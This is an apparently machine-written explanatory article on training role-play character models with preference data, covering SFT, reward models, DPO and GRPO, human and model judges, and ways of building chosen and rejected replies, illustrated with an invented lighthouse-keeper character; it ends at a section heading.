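# Preference optimization and reinforcement learning for role-play quality and user engagement

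## Role-play models and training on preferences

A character model is a language model that speaks as a given persona instead of as a general assistant. The persona may come from a novel or a game, or a user may have just invented it. The model works from a character profile, which describes the persona's traits, history and manner, includes instructions, and is placed before the conversation by the software. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a particularly practical form, a single model that plays any character from such a profile alone. The paper lists companionship, interactive stories and game characters among its uses.

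A companion app is a consumer product in which people chat with personas for company, romance or entertainment. A California law, *CA SB243*, defines a companion chatbot partly by its capacity for "meeting a user's social needs". Replika gives each user one character to shape, while HiWaifu and Linky are more like marketplaces of ready-made characters. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps screen by screen. They cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025. They also cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users.

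Chai Research and Meta have the two best-documented production programs. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai used records of user behavior to choose which replies its app sent. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) covers fifteen generations of Meta's character chat models, the last eight of which the company deployed on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

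### A task with no correct answer

Ilse is a character invented for this example. Her profile says she has kept a lighthouse on a bare rock for thirty-one years. She is blunt, knows about weather, lamps and wrecks, and dislikes small talk. A user who has visited twice before greets her, asks how her day was, and says the sea looks pretty tonight. The model produces two candidate replies.

Reply A: "Fog till noon. I cleaned the lens. If you want to talk about pretty, try the gulls."

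Reply B: "Oh, it was wonderful, and even better now you're here! I love evenings like this. Tell me all about your day!"

Both replies are fluent, harmless and on topic. Most people who have read the profile would pick A, but A is not *correct* in the way that 12 is the correct answer to 7 + 5. One reader might think Ilse would ignore the question, and another might think she would speak more gently to the user on a third visit. Thousands of other replies would be as good as A but have few words in common with it.

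Xu and colleagues write that role-play replies are "rarely objectively correct or incorrect". *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with three language models playing Sasuke Uchiha, from the manga *Naruto*, in the same scene. Their replies all differ, and it is hard to say which is best. Other kinds of writing present the same difficulty. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. There is no correct answer, but a reader can still choose one, and that choice is enough to train a model on.

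Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using rewards that a program can check. *Character-R1* (2026) does this partly by measuring how much a reply overlaps with a reference reply, though it concedes that role-play has no objective final answer. Overlap seems a poor way to judge Ilse's replies, since a perfect line would score low if the reference's writer hadn't thought of it. Irvine and colleagues had already raised this objection to overlap scores for social chatbots. So most of this work relies on people's preferences, either stated or inferred from their behavior.

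### Imitation comes first

Preference training rarely starts from nothing. Developers first apply supervised fine-tuning, or SFT: they collect examples of good replies and train the model to reproduce them. Write x for the context (profile plus conversation so far) and y for a reply made up of tokens, the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time. The model, which from here on is also called the policy and written π, assigns each possible next token a probability. SFT minimizes

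loss = − Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

which is the sum, over every token of the example reply, of how surprised the model was by it. After a few thousand gruff lines from a writer who understands Ilse, the model finds gruff lines less surprising and writes more of them. The choice of examples matters a lot here. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned on novels and literature because ordinary conversational data had given them bland replies.

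SFT on good Ilse lines doesn't teach the model that reply B is a mistake. As Lambert points out, SFT updates the model token by token towards one specific text, whereas preference training works on whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid. Reply B is a likely mistake because the underlying model has usually been trained extensively to be a warm and helpful assistant. *ArcANE* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes a widely reported failure in which role-playing models gradually lose their persona and turn generic even while the context remains intact.

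Training on preferences also has a practical advantage, because it is easier to find someone who can tell which of two replies sounds more like Ilse than to find someone who can write her well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

### From choices to scores

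A preference pair consists of two replies to the same context, one marked chosen and the other rejected. To turn a heap of such pairs into something a model can optimize, nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every reply has a hidden score r and that the chance of one reply beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

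The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, A wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of winning, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. If A's score is lower by 1, the chance is 27%.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs such a score for a context and a reply. Its training loss on each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the judge chose Ilse's reply A over B, the loss is 0.31 when the model scores A one point above B and 1.31 when it scores A one point below. Training reduces the loss by raising A's score relative to B's.

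The formula depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding five points to both changes nothing, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own, and the pairs alone do not determine how a score for Ilse compares with one for a pirate in another conversation. The formula also does not distinguish mild preference from disagreement among judges. A gap of 1 could mean that each judge mildly prefers A, or that 73% of judges love A and the rest cannot stand it, which is a very different result for a companion app. Fang and colleagues add that the loss treats every pair alike, although in role-play the distance between chosen and rejected replies varies widely and the labels are noisy.

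### Raising the score without losing the model

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy to write replies that score highly. Left unchecked, this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it was trained on. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy after SFT:

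maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's replies. If the policy is now 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a reply, that reply contributes a penalty of about 3β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early use of the penalty, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, combined it with the sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning that many later projects copied. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are reliable and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

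The choice of β has a large effect on the trained model. The policy that best satisfies the objective multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes B nine times for every A, and the reward model scores A one point higher. Considering just these two replies, a β of 1 raises A's share from 10% to 23%. With β at 0.5, the share is 45%. At 0.1, it is above 99.9%, and Ilse almost never says that her day was wonderful. This is the desired result if the extra point reflected her character, but if it reflected some quirk of the judges, the model has learned that quirk just as thoroughly.

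Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same optimum without training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the known form of the best policy can be turned around, so that the score of a reply is expressed through the policy itself: r equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the context. That last term would be very expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same context, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a preference pair, with y_c chosen and y_r rejected:

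L_DPO = −log σ( β · log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) )

Each update makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

Because the loss depends on relative probabilities, it can fall even when the preferred reply becomes less likely. Suppose the starting model gives A, the preferred reply, a probability of 1% and B 9% (real probabilities of whole replies are far smaller). If training lowers A to 0.5% and B to 0.9%, the relative margin between them widens and the loss falls, but the model is now less likely to write A. *ACTOR* (2026), which applies DPO to actions that characters take in novels, warns that the method may only widen the margin between two options without making in-character behavior more probable when the model writes freely.

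Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, again uses a separate source of scores and trains the model on its own replies. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics. The policy writes a group of replies to one context, and a reward model or an AI judge scores each. The method subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the group's spread. Training then makes replies above zero more likely and those below zero less likely. A cap limits the size of each update, and the same drift penalty as before usually applies. If four attempts at Ilse score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the method reinforces the last, discourages the first and leaves the middle two alone.

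Dividing by the spread can make small differences in score count as much as large ones. Four replies scoring 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 push the model exactly as much as replies scoring 1, 2, 2 and 3. Lambert discusses this bias for questions with right and wrong answers. It seems to be a bigger problem in role-play, where a hundredth of a point is probably noise.

### Fidelity, enjoyment and engagement

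None of these formulas defines "preferred". A judge may choose reply A because it sounds like Ilse, or because it was more fun to read. A company may skip the judge and count a reply as preferred if the user kept typing. The same formulas apply to all three criteria, but each criterion trains the model toward a different goal.

Character fidelity is how well a reply fits the profile's personality, knowledge, tone and situation. Anyone who has the profile can assess it. Enjoyment is the user's pleasure in the reply at that moment, which the user knows directly but an annotator can only guess. Commercial engagement is what the company counts afterwards: messages sent, days on which users return, and subscriptions. Irvine and colleagues link enjoyment to engagement through what they call a simple assumption, that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return more often.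 The assumption is reasonable, but longer chats and more frequent returns don't show that users enjoyed the replies. For example, Rauh and colleagues found that whenever a HiWaifu user closes a chat, a pop-up suggests similar characters to talk to, which may well produce more chatting even if the user didn't enjoy the last chat.

Researchers already separate fidelity from appeal when they collect data. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on role consistency and attractiveness as distinct abilities. Fang and colleagues gathered 4,873 expert-labeled pairs for consistency with a character's identity and background, and 4,600 for attractiveness. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had annotators rank replies by how engaging they were. In a separate exercise, annotators mildly challenged the character to see whether it would hold to its description.

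Training can also move these qualities in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a structured way of reasoning about its character and then trained it with GRPO. Its average over four role-play measures rose from 41.3 to 45.8, but its character fidelity fell from 37.4 to 34.5, even though the reward included a rating for character consistency. A Llama model of similar size improved on both scores. Because the reasoning format changed along with the training, GRPO may not be the only cause of Qwen's drop in fidelity.

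The conflicts are easy to produce with Ilse. A user who has had a miserable day at work may enjoy reply B more than reply A because it is kind, and kindness is what they wanted at that moment. But reply B fails as a portrayal of Ilse, and if enough tired people reward it, she will become indistinguishable from every other friendly character in the app.

Suppose the user asks Ilse how she got through the winter when the supply boat never came. She tells the whole story in six stark sentences, and the user goes to sleep content. Fidelity and enjoyment are both high, but the session is over. If she had stopped just as a sail appeared and promised the rest for tomorrow, the user might have been irritated but would quite likely have come back. A reward based on return visits would therefore favor the cliffhanger, even though a blunt woman with no patience for games would not tell the story that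 way.

This problem can affect even the opening greeting. Reply A gives the user little to answer, which fits a character who dislikes small talk, while reply B ends by asking for more. If the training label is whether the user sent another message, B will tend to be the chosen reply and A the rejected one. The reward model then learns to score B higher, and both DPO and GRPO will train the model to play Ilse as someone who chats about her lovely day.

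## Getting reliable judgments of in-character quality

A judge asked only which of Ilse's replies is better must decide how much her gruffness matters relative to charm or conversational flow. Two careful judges can weigh these differently and choose different replies, so the developer cannot tell whether a disagreement reflects taste or a mistake. Judges therefore need instructions on what to look for and what counts as a failure.

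### Criteria that a judge can apply

RoleRMBench (Ding et al.) divides role-play quality into seven capabilities. In the table below, the middle column condenses the paper's definitions, and the last column applies them to Ilse.

| Capability | What a good reply does | How Ilse could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Opens a story, moves it forward and works in what the user adds | The user says a rowboat has hit the rocks, and she carries on about the lens |
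| Scene transition | Moves smoothly between times and places | The user skips to morning, and she is still lighting the evening lamp |
| Role consistency | Keeps identity, tone and outlook, even under pressure | She gives reply B, about her wonderful day |
| Instruction following | Does what the user asks, or refuses in character | Asked for a two-line log entry, she writes a page |
| Safety | Avoids unsafe content without leaving the character | She encourages a user to swim out to the rock at night |
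| Multi-turn coherence | Remembers and does not contradict earlier turns | The supply boat never came, yet she praises its coffee |
| Attractiveness | Holds interest through expression, tension and feeling | She answers every message with "Foggy." |

Most of these definitions describe something two people can check in the transcript, such as whether the supply boat came, but attractiveness is harder to check. Ding and colleagues found that the models they tested varied most on attractiveness, and they connect this to disagreement among their human annotators.

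To collect training data, Ding and colleagues had annotators rank five replies to the same message. The annotators read the profile and the conversation, picked the best and worst replies, and then ordered the rest. They could rank a reply worst for forgetting the persona, contradicting earlier events or repeating old content, and they ranked replies lower for running much over 80 words. Even experienced annotators found the full ranking difficult. In uncertain cases, several experts rechecked only the best and worst replies.

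Some of the rules in this guide reward engagement instead of fidelity. Annotators should mark a reply that halts the conversation as the worst. The best reply should show empathy and encourage further interaction, and if all five are mediocre, annotators should choose the one most likely to keep the dialogue going. Ilse's reply A could easily lose to reply B under these rules. This seems a serious weakness in an otherwise careful guide, because it biases the data towards chattiness before anyone has counted users' messages. A team that wants Ilse to stay blunt needs to ask annotators about fidelity separately.

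Judges can also mistake polish for quality. Many of the good replies in RoleRMBench began as lines from novels and scripts, while the bad ones came from a language model. Annotators disagreed on 14.2% of these pairs, partly because the human lines sometimes looked less polished. After a model rephrased the human lines in a similar style, disagreement fell to 2.8%. Ding and colleagues say that the rephrasing left the meaning and role-play quality unchanged. That may hold for most characters, but much of Ilse's personality is in her clipped sentences, and smoothing them could remove what the judge should notice.

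### Static and live judging at Meta

Meta's annotators see the character's name, traits and instructions, the conversation so far, and the latest reply or replies. Nie and colleagues describe two methods. In static annotation, the annotator reads an existing conversation and judges only its last reply. In live-chat annotation, the annotator talks to the character and judges each reply as it arrives. Static annotation makes it easy to show the same pair of replies to several people, while live-chat annotators know what they wanted from each message they typed.

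With either method, annotators may answer questions about a reply, rank two replies by how engaging they are, or rewrite a poor one. The questions changed with the product, but annotators always had to say whether the reply was a false refusal, as when Ilse won't describe a wreck because people drowned in it. They also always had to say whether it was templated, meaning it repeats a stock phrase or pattern. If Ilse closes every conversation with "the sea keeps her own counsel", an annotator who has seen the line only once may think it's rather good.

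Meta separately checks whether the character stays true to its description, also in live chat, with the relevant traits highlighted on the screen. The annotator mildly challenges these traits, perhaps by telling Ilse to admit that she loves having visitors. At each turn, the annotator sees two replies, tags any that violate the description and, if both do, writes one that doesn't. In such mildly adversarial chats, violations fell from 26.6% for the second version of the model to 5.8% for the eighth, although a language model counted them.

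Live judgments were harder to predict. Meta's last reported reward model agreed with 74.6% of the static preferences and 65.0% of the live ones. Nie and colleagues point to the changing nature of live conversation. People may also judge less consistently while chatting, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

### When annotators disagree

Nie and colleagues also tested how much annotator agreement matters. Three annotators independently judged each preference pair in a set drawn from user traffic. The researchers then built three training sets: one with only the unanimous pairs, one with every label, including contradictory ones, and one with a single randomly chosen label per pair. They tested the resulting reward models on unanimous pairs and on pairs with one randomly chosen label. The pointwise model scores each reply separately, while the pairwise model takes both replies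 together and picks one.

| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.01% | 66.84% | 59.10% | 67.08% |
| Unanimous only | 59.02% | 70.86% | 60.60% | 72.87% |
| All three labels | 58.94% | 70.59% | 61.50% | 72.08% |
| One random label | 60.18% | 70.96% | 60.70% | 72.50% |

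Training on unanimous pairs did not appear to improve the pointwise model on the single-label test, but it raised the model's score on the unanimous test by four points. The pairwise model improved on both, by 1.5 to 2.4 points on the single-label test and at least twice as much on the unanimous test. Training on one random label per pair worked about as well as training on unanimous pairs, and the labels would cost a third as much to collect.

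Noise does more damage in a test set because each label there serves as the correct answer. Suppose annotators agree on half the pairs and label the rest at random. A perfect reward model would score only 75%, because it would match the random labels half the time. If a model improved from 70% to 80% on the pairs annotators agree on, its overall score would rise only from 60% to 65%. A larger test set would measure that five-point gain more precisely but wouldn't increase it.

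In training, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If two in three annotators prefer the gruff Ilse, about a third of the labels will favor the chatty one, but over thousands of pairs the majority still moves the model towards gruffness. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-to-one preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.7. The model learns a smaller gap than it would from unanimous labels, but in the right direction.

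Unanimous judgments can also be wrong. Three annotators choosing at random between two replies would all agree a quarter of the time, and three who all favor warm replies will agree on the warmer one even when it is out of character for Ilse. The unanimous pairs are also likely to be easier, so 71% overstates how well the model would do on ordinary traffic.

Cheap labels may not always be good enough for training either. Ding and colleagues found that removing uncertain rankings made their smaller reward model train more steadily. The kind of noise probably matters. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), six experts graded role-play replies as good, normal or bad. The paper counts a disagreement as genuine only if annotators put the replies in the same order but differ on the size of the gap. That is too strict for role-play, where two people may genuinely disagree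 about whether Ilse should soften on a third visit.

### Language models as judges

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have a language model score role-play. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models have a more basic ability, recognizing who is speaking. Each question gives two turns of dialogue from a novel, script or video, names the first speaker, and offers four or five profiles for the second. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time, against 90.8% for human volunteers. In one question, Harry Potter wonders privately why Ron doesn't understand, and the other speaker calls him "Harry" in reply. A later version of Gemini gave Hermione a 75% chance of being that speaker and Ron 10%, because the tone seemed too measured for Ron.

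The two percentages come from different sets of questions. The researchers had kept only questions on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer at most 50% confidence, and the volunteers saw a sample of those that a third model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently got wrong. It is still striking that people easily avoided those mistakes. But a judge scoring Ilse is already told who is speaking, so the test does not measure how often such a judge would choose the wrong reply. Two ByteDance models with extra role-play training did no better at the task than the general models they came from, and sometimes did worse, which matters for anyone considering letting a character model grade itself.

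*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to the judge's actual job. In the easy cases, the judge scored a reply against the personality it was written for and against the opposite one. GPT-5.4 gave the right match the higher score 97% of the time. The hard cases used near misses, such as a reply written for a different trait in the same scene. GPT-5.4 scored the right match above both alternatives in only about 45% of these. The five-point scale probably explains some of the drop, since ties counted as failures. In head-to-head comparisons, with ties counted as half, GPT-5.4 scored 79%.

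Li and colleagues got better results from an open Qwen2.5 model by replacing the overall score with narrower questions about what the speaker is trying to do, how they treat the other person and how they use language. The model's strict score on the hard cases rose from 36.5% to 68.2%. The method also replaced whole-number ratings with the model's probabilities for each answer, which makes ties rarer. The head-to-head gain was smaller, at nine points.

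*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated stories, accepts a model as a judge if it agrees with the human majority at least as well as the humans agree among themselves. GPT-5.1 would narrowly fail this standard in *From Facts to Insights* (2026), where its scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, who correlated at 0.88 with each other. The judge in *PHASE-Tree* (2026) had a lower correlation of 0.59 on character but would come much closer to passing, because agreement among the annotators was 0.57 to 0.64. Anyone reporting that a judge is "as good as people" should therefore say how well the people agreed. *PHASE-Tree* also found that the ranking of methods on character depended on which model was the judge.

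Raw agreement can mislead as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two judges who each choose the first reply half the time will agree on half the pairs by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.70. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on general chat and found that 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. The raw figure excludes pairs that people had called ties, which probably explains part of the difference from 0.70. Role-play has plenty of near-ties, so raw agreement can overstate a judge's reliability there too. Judges do better on concrete questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model deciding whether a reply broke a specific rule reached a kappa of 0.71 with human annotators, who reached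 0.76 with one another.

Length may matter mostly when little else separates the replies, which would explain why two studies got different results. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, looked at pairs that people called a tie but the judge did not, and found that the judge chose the longer reply 68.7% of the time. The bias also differs between models, and according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), a correction designed for one provider's models may not work on another's.

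Polish is probably the bigger danger for a character like Ilse. Li and colleagues found that judges often gave high scores to plausible replies that didn't fit the personality. In a small pilot with five annotators, *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) found that its judge overrated one model's florid, empathic style. The judge's empathy ratings were also 0.18 points above the human average in early turns and 0.50 points above it in late ones. Reply B is longer, warmer and smoother than reply A, so all of these biases would raise its score.

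Asking a judge model the same question repeatedly won't reveal a consistent bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly consistent verdicts across runs but clearly favored replies in one position. Showing the judge each pair in both orders can detect this bias. Ding and colleagues used this method and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order.

### Choosing who judges

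Experts can follow long guidelines and notice slow changes across a conversation. Xu and colleagues paid five PhD students familiar with role-play to compare whole conversations instead of single replies, because a character has more time to drift in a whole conversation. But people who study language models may not share the tastes of people who use companion apps, and 20 test scenes per model is a small sample.

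Fans are probably better judges of a famous character's voice and history. A longtime reader of *Naruto* will notice a line that Sasuke would never say, though fans can be attached to their own version of him. For a character without fans, such as Ilse, the best authority is whoever wrote the profile.

Ordinary users can report their own enjoyment, but they are less suited to judging fidelity to a character's profile, which they may never have read. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators because user signals remained noisy after extensive filtering, and because the researchers could control the quality and mix of the annotations.

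For most teams, it makes sense for trained annotators or character creators to judge fidelity and for users to report enjoyment, with the two sets of labels kept separate. Several people should judge each test pair, but one is usually enough for a training pair. A model judge, preferably asked narrow questions, can then label pairs at scale once it has passed a human-labeled test. That test should include many pairs in which the right reply is shorter and ruder.

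## Building chosen and rejected replies for character fidelity

A model trained on a preference pair can learn any difference between the chosen and rejected replies, because the pair doesn't record why the judge chose one. Ilse's gruff reply A has 17 words and no exclamation marks, while the chatty reply B has 21 words and two exclamation marks, and asks the user to say more. A judge may choose A because it sounds like Ilse, but a model trained on this pair could just as well learn to write less or to stop inviting conversation. Over thousands of pairs, these incidental differences cancel out only if each appears about equally often in chosen and rejected replies. Anyone building pairs therefore has to decide where both replies come from and how they may differ.

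### Ranking sampled replies

The most direct method is to sample several replies to one context and have people rank them. If the replies come from the character model itself, the pairs show mistakes that it really makes. But a ranking is only relative. If the model writes five versions of reply B, one of them still comes first, and training then favors a chirpy Ilse over a slightly chirpier one. (A user who asks for a regeneration also gives the app two replies to compare, though the choice may reflect taste more than fidelity.)

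Ding and colleagues had annotators rank five replies at a time and compared three ways of turning each ranking into pairs. The table numbers the replies from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Method | Pairs, better reply first | Pairs per ranking | Chance that a new judge agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors only | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 | 4 | 62% |
| Best and worst against the rest | 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 1–5, 2–5, 3–5, 4–5 | 7 | 75% |
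| All pairs | The seven above plus 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 | 10 | 72% |

The last column is an illustration, not a result from the paper. It was calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula, assuming that each reply's true score is half a point above the next one's. A new judge would then have only a 62% chance of preferring reply 1 to reply 2, but an 88% chance of preferring it to reply 5.

The three methods produced roughly 140,000, 220,000 and 290,000 pairs from about 35,000 annotated sessions. The reward model failed to converge on the neighbor pairs. Ding and colleagues attribute this to a weak training signal, because neighboring replies are so close that the comparisons don't produce a coherent overall order. The illustration suggests a related reason, that judges disagree most about neighbors. The neighbor set was also half the size of the all-pairs set, which may have contributed to the failure.

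The other two methods worked better, but neither improved steadily throughout training. With best-and-worst pairs, the model improved quickly and then its accuracy fluctuated. With all pairs, it improved steadily for two passes through the data and got worse in the third. The researchers then used majority votes and a second check to remove uncertain comparisons. After filtering, both methods trained more steadily and reached higher accuracy, and the all-pairs model kept its gains to the end of training. They did not retry neighbor pairs on the filtered data, so it remains possible that cleaner labels would have made that method work.

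Using all pairs seems a sensible default for a team that already has full rankings. A team without them can save a lot of work by having annotators pick only the best and worst of five replies, which determines seven of the ten pairs. The other three pairs compare the middle replies, which annotators have the most trouble ranking anyway.

### Rewriting a reply that failed

When every sampled reply is out of character, someone has to write a better one. When Meta's annotators tested whether characters stayed true to their descriptions, they did this whenever both replies they were shown failed. A failed reply and its rewrite make a natural pair because they show a real mistake and how to correct it.

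A pair works better when the chosen reply is a small edit of the rejected one. If the annotator changes only the sentence in which Ilse begs to hear about the user's day, the two replies differ only in the mistake. If the annotator writes a new reply, the two also differ in vocabulary, rhythm and probably length. An annotator who rewrites lines for fifty characters may give them all the same dry wit, and the model may then learn the annotator's voice instead of the characters' voices. Nie and colleagues also had a language model write alternative replies, using rewriting instructions from experts. This is cheaper, but the replies then reflect the habits of the language model that wrote them instead of the annotator's.

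Corrective pairs can work very well on a narrow fault. Meta's characters often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and its reward model tended to favor the English replies. The developers collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model, and built SFT and DPO examples from failures in live traffic. On a deliberately hard test, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. That drop reflects all of these changes together, so it doesn't show what the pairs would have achieved alone. A reply in the wrong language is also much easier to spot than one that is slightly out of character.

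### Taking the chosen reply from a book

A novelist has already written what each character does next, and *ACTOR* turns this into training data. A language model reads a book and extracts the moments when a character makes a real choice, which may be a remark, an act or a deliberate silence. The character's actual behavior becomes the chosen reply. The model also invents three counterfactuals, which are things someone might plausibly do in that scene but this character would not.

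The pipeline then rewrites the counterfactuals to match the real action in length, form and register, and uses the one closest in length as the rejected reply for training. This produced 270,856 pairs from 115 works. The chosen and rejected replies both have a median length of 13 words, and their average lengths differ by less than half a word. The pipeline also replaces names with labels such as "Character 1" to make it harder for a model to answer from its memory of the book.

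The researchers tested the models by asking them to pick the real action from four options.

| Base model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Gain on unseen books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 80.2% | 8.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.0% | 86.0% | 8.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2% | 78.0% | 7.0 points |

In one test case, a character who is recognizably Scrooge after his change of heart pretends to be stern with a clerk who is late for work. The untrained 7B model had him punish the clerk, while the trained one had him raise the clerk's salary, as Dickens did. This is a good example of what source-text pairs can teach, because someone who knew only that Scrooge is a miser would expect the punishment.

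Picking an action is easier than writing one, though. In open-ended scenes scored by a language model, the 7B model's character fidelity rose from 21.9 to 41.1 and Llama's from 16.4 to 21.1. The 14B model was best at picking actions, but its fidelity score fell from 43.0 to 38.5, though its average over four measures improved. In a scene from *Wuthering Heights*, the trained 7B model wrote Heathcliff's refusal to eat under the name of Ellen Dean, the housekeeper who had brought him the food.

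Some of the accuracy gain may also come from clues in the wording. In one printed test case, a chambermaid decides whether to share a secret. The correct option has her "promise" that she won't tell, while in the three wrong ones she speaks "greedily", "haughtily" and "eagerly". In another, a young man behaves agreeably when he meets a baronet's daughter, and the wrong options involve open disdain, slavish deference and an ardently pressed hand. A reader could guess both answers without knowing the characters. Other printed cases lack such clues, and accuracy fell when the researchers removed the profile or recent events, so the models do use the context. But they may also have learned that the mildest option is usually right, which would make them worse at playing characters who aren't mild.

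The method can do little for Ilse because she doesn't come from a novel. The writer of her profile could supply a few dozen scenes, but not a quarter of a million.

### Making a good reply worse

It is much easier to spoil a good reply than to write one, and a program can do it at scale. Fang and colleagues describe three ways of producing worse rejected replies. They use them on pairs whose two replies their reward model can barely tell apart. (Their training loss also takes account of the gap between the replies.)

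Their example is Doraemon, a robot cat from a Japanese comic. The schoolboy Nobita has an exam coming up and begs him for a gadget called memory bread. In the chosen reply, Doraemon grudgingly lends it to him, warns him not to eat too much and rummages in his pouch. In the original rejected reply, Doraemon refuses, scolds Nobita for never studying and stomps angrily.

A strong language model rewrites the rejected reply to be less fluent and engaging, producing a flat "I'm not helping you this time." Pairs like this teach a character model to be lively. They could also teach it to write longer replies, since the rejected reply has six words and the chosen one has 31. Both lessons would make the model worse at playing Ilse, because a short, flat answer is often right for her.

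To swap the character profile, the method gives the model another character's profile and has it continue the same conversation. The new reply may be fluent and full of personality, but it portrays the wrong character. This seems the most useful of the three for fidelity, because a judge must consider who should be speaking before rejecting the reply. The printed example loses this advantage because it begins by announcing that the speaker is Shizuka, not Doraemon, so a model could reject it without knowing anything about either character.

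The method removes actions and expression from the rejected replies by deleting material such as "(stomps angrily)". Training on these pairs teaches the model to show characters' feelings through gestures, which many users of companion apps probably enjoy. But if the chosen replies nearly always contain stage directions and the rejected ones don't, the model will learn to add stage directions for every character. Ilse's reply A has none, so it would look like a rejected reply.

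Another problem with all three is that they alter a reply that was already the worse one. Doraemon lends the bread in the chosen reply and refuses in the rejected one. Even without the stomp, the replies still differ in what he decides to do. That difference hardly matters for widening the quality gap, which was the researchers' aim. To teach one particular lesson, it would be better to copy the *chosen* reply and make the copy worse in just one way.

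Fang and colleagues used the rewritten pairs to retrain their reward model over several rounds. In each round, they added the pairs the model separated confidently and rewritten versions of those it separated worst, then trained it again. Starting from 2,250 expert-labeled pairs, the model's average agreement with human choices rose from 58.8% to 62.1% over four rounds. Starting from 4,800, it rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds, then fell back to 61.3% after four. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to noisy data. The same pattern could arise if the model learned a shortcut from the rewritten replies, but each round mixed these with unaltered pairs, so the two explanations can't be distinguished from these figures.

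Another way to get a bad reply is to withhold information from the model. Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, generated rejected replies from a prompt that marks both the character and the user as "unknown". Without Ilse's profile, the model would probably answer her visitor with something close to reply B, which fails to use the profile, the fault that matters most here. Sometimes the uninformed reply will still be good, for example when the user has only asked what time it is, and someone needs to remove those pairs. The same researchers found that role-play models lost the most quality when users' languages and cultures differed from those in the training data, so pairs should vary the user as well as the character.

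*PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) also creates rejected replies by degrading good ones, in this case replies written to fit a numerical personality profile, such as high extraversion and low agreeableness. With the full method, a 1-billion-parameter model's answers to a personality questionnaire came 11.7 points closer to the target on a 100-point scale, while a 3-billion-parameter model's came only 0.9 points closer. The method also includes new prompts and supervised fine-tuning, so these gains are weak evidence of the pairs' effect.

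Many synthetic pairs are unusable, whichever method produces them. When Ding and colleagues built their test set, they kept a pair only if the chosen reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. Of 1,000 candidate pairs, 713 passed an automatic filter and only 172 then passed human review. Training data can tolerate more noise than a test set, but a team that skips human review can expect many of its pairs to reinforce something other than what it intended.

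### Shortcuts

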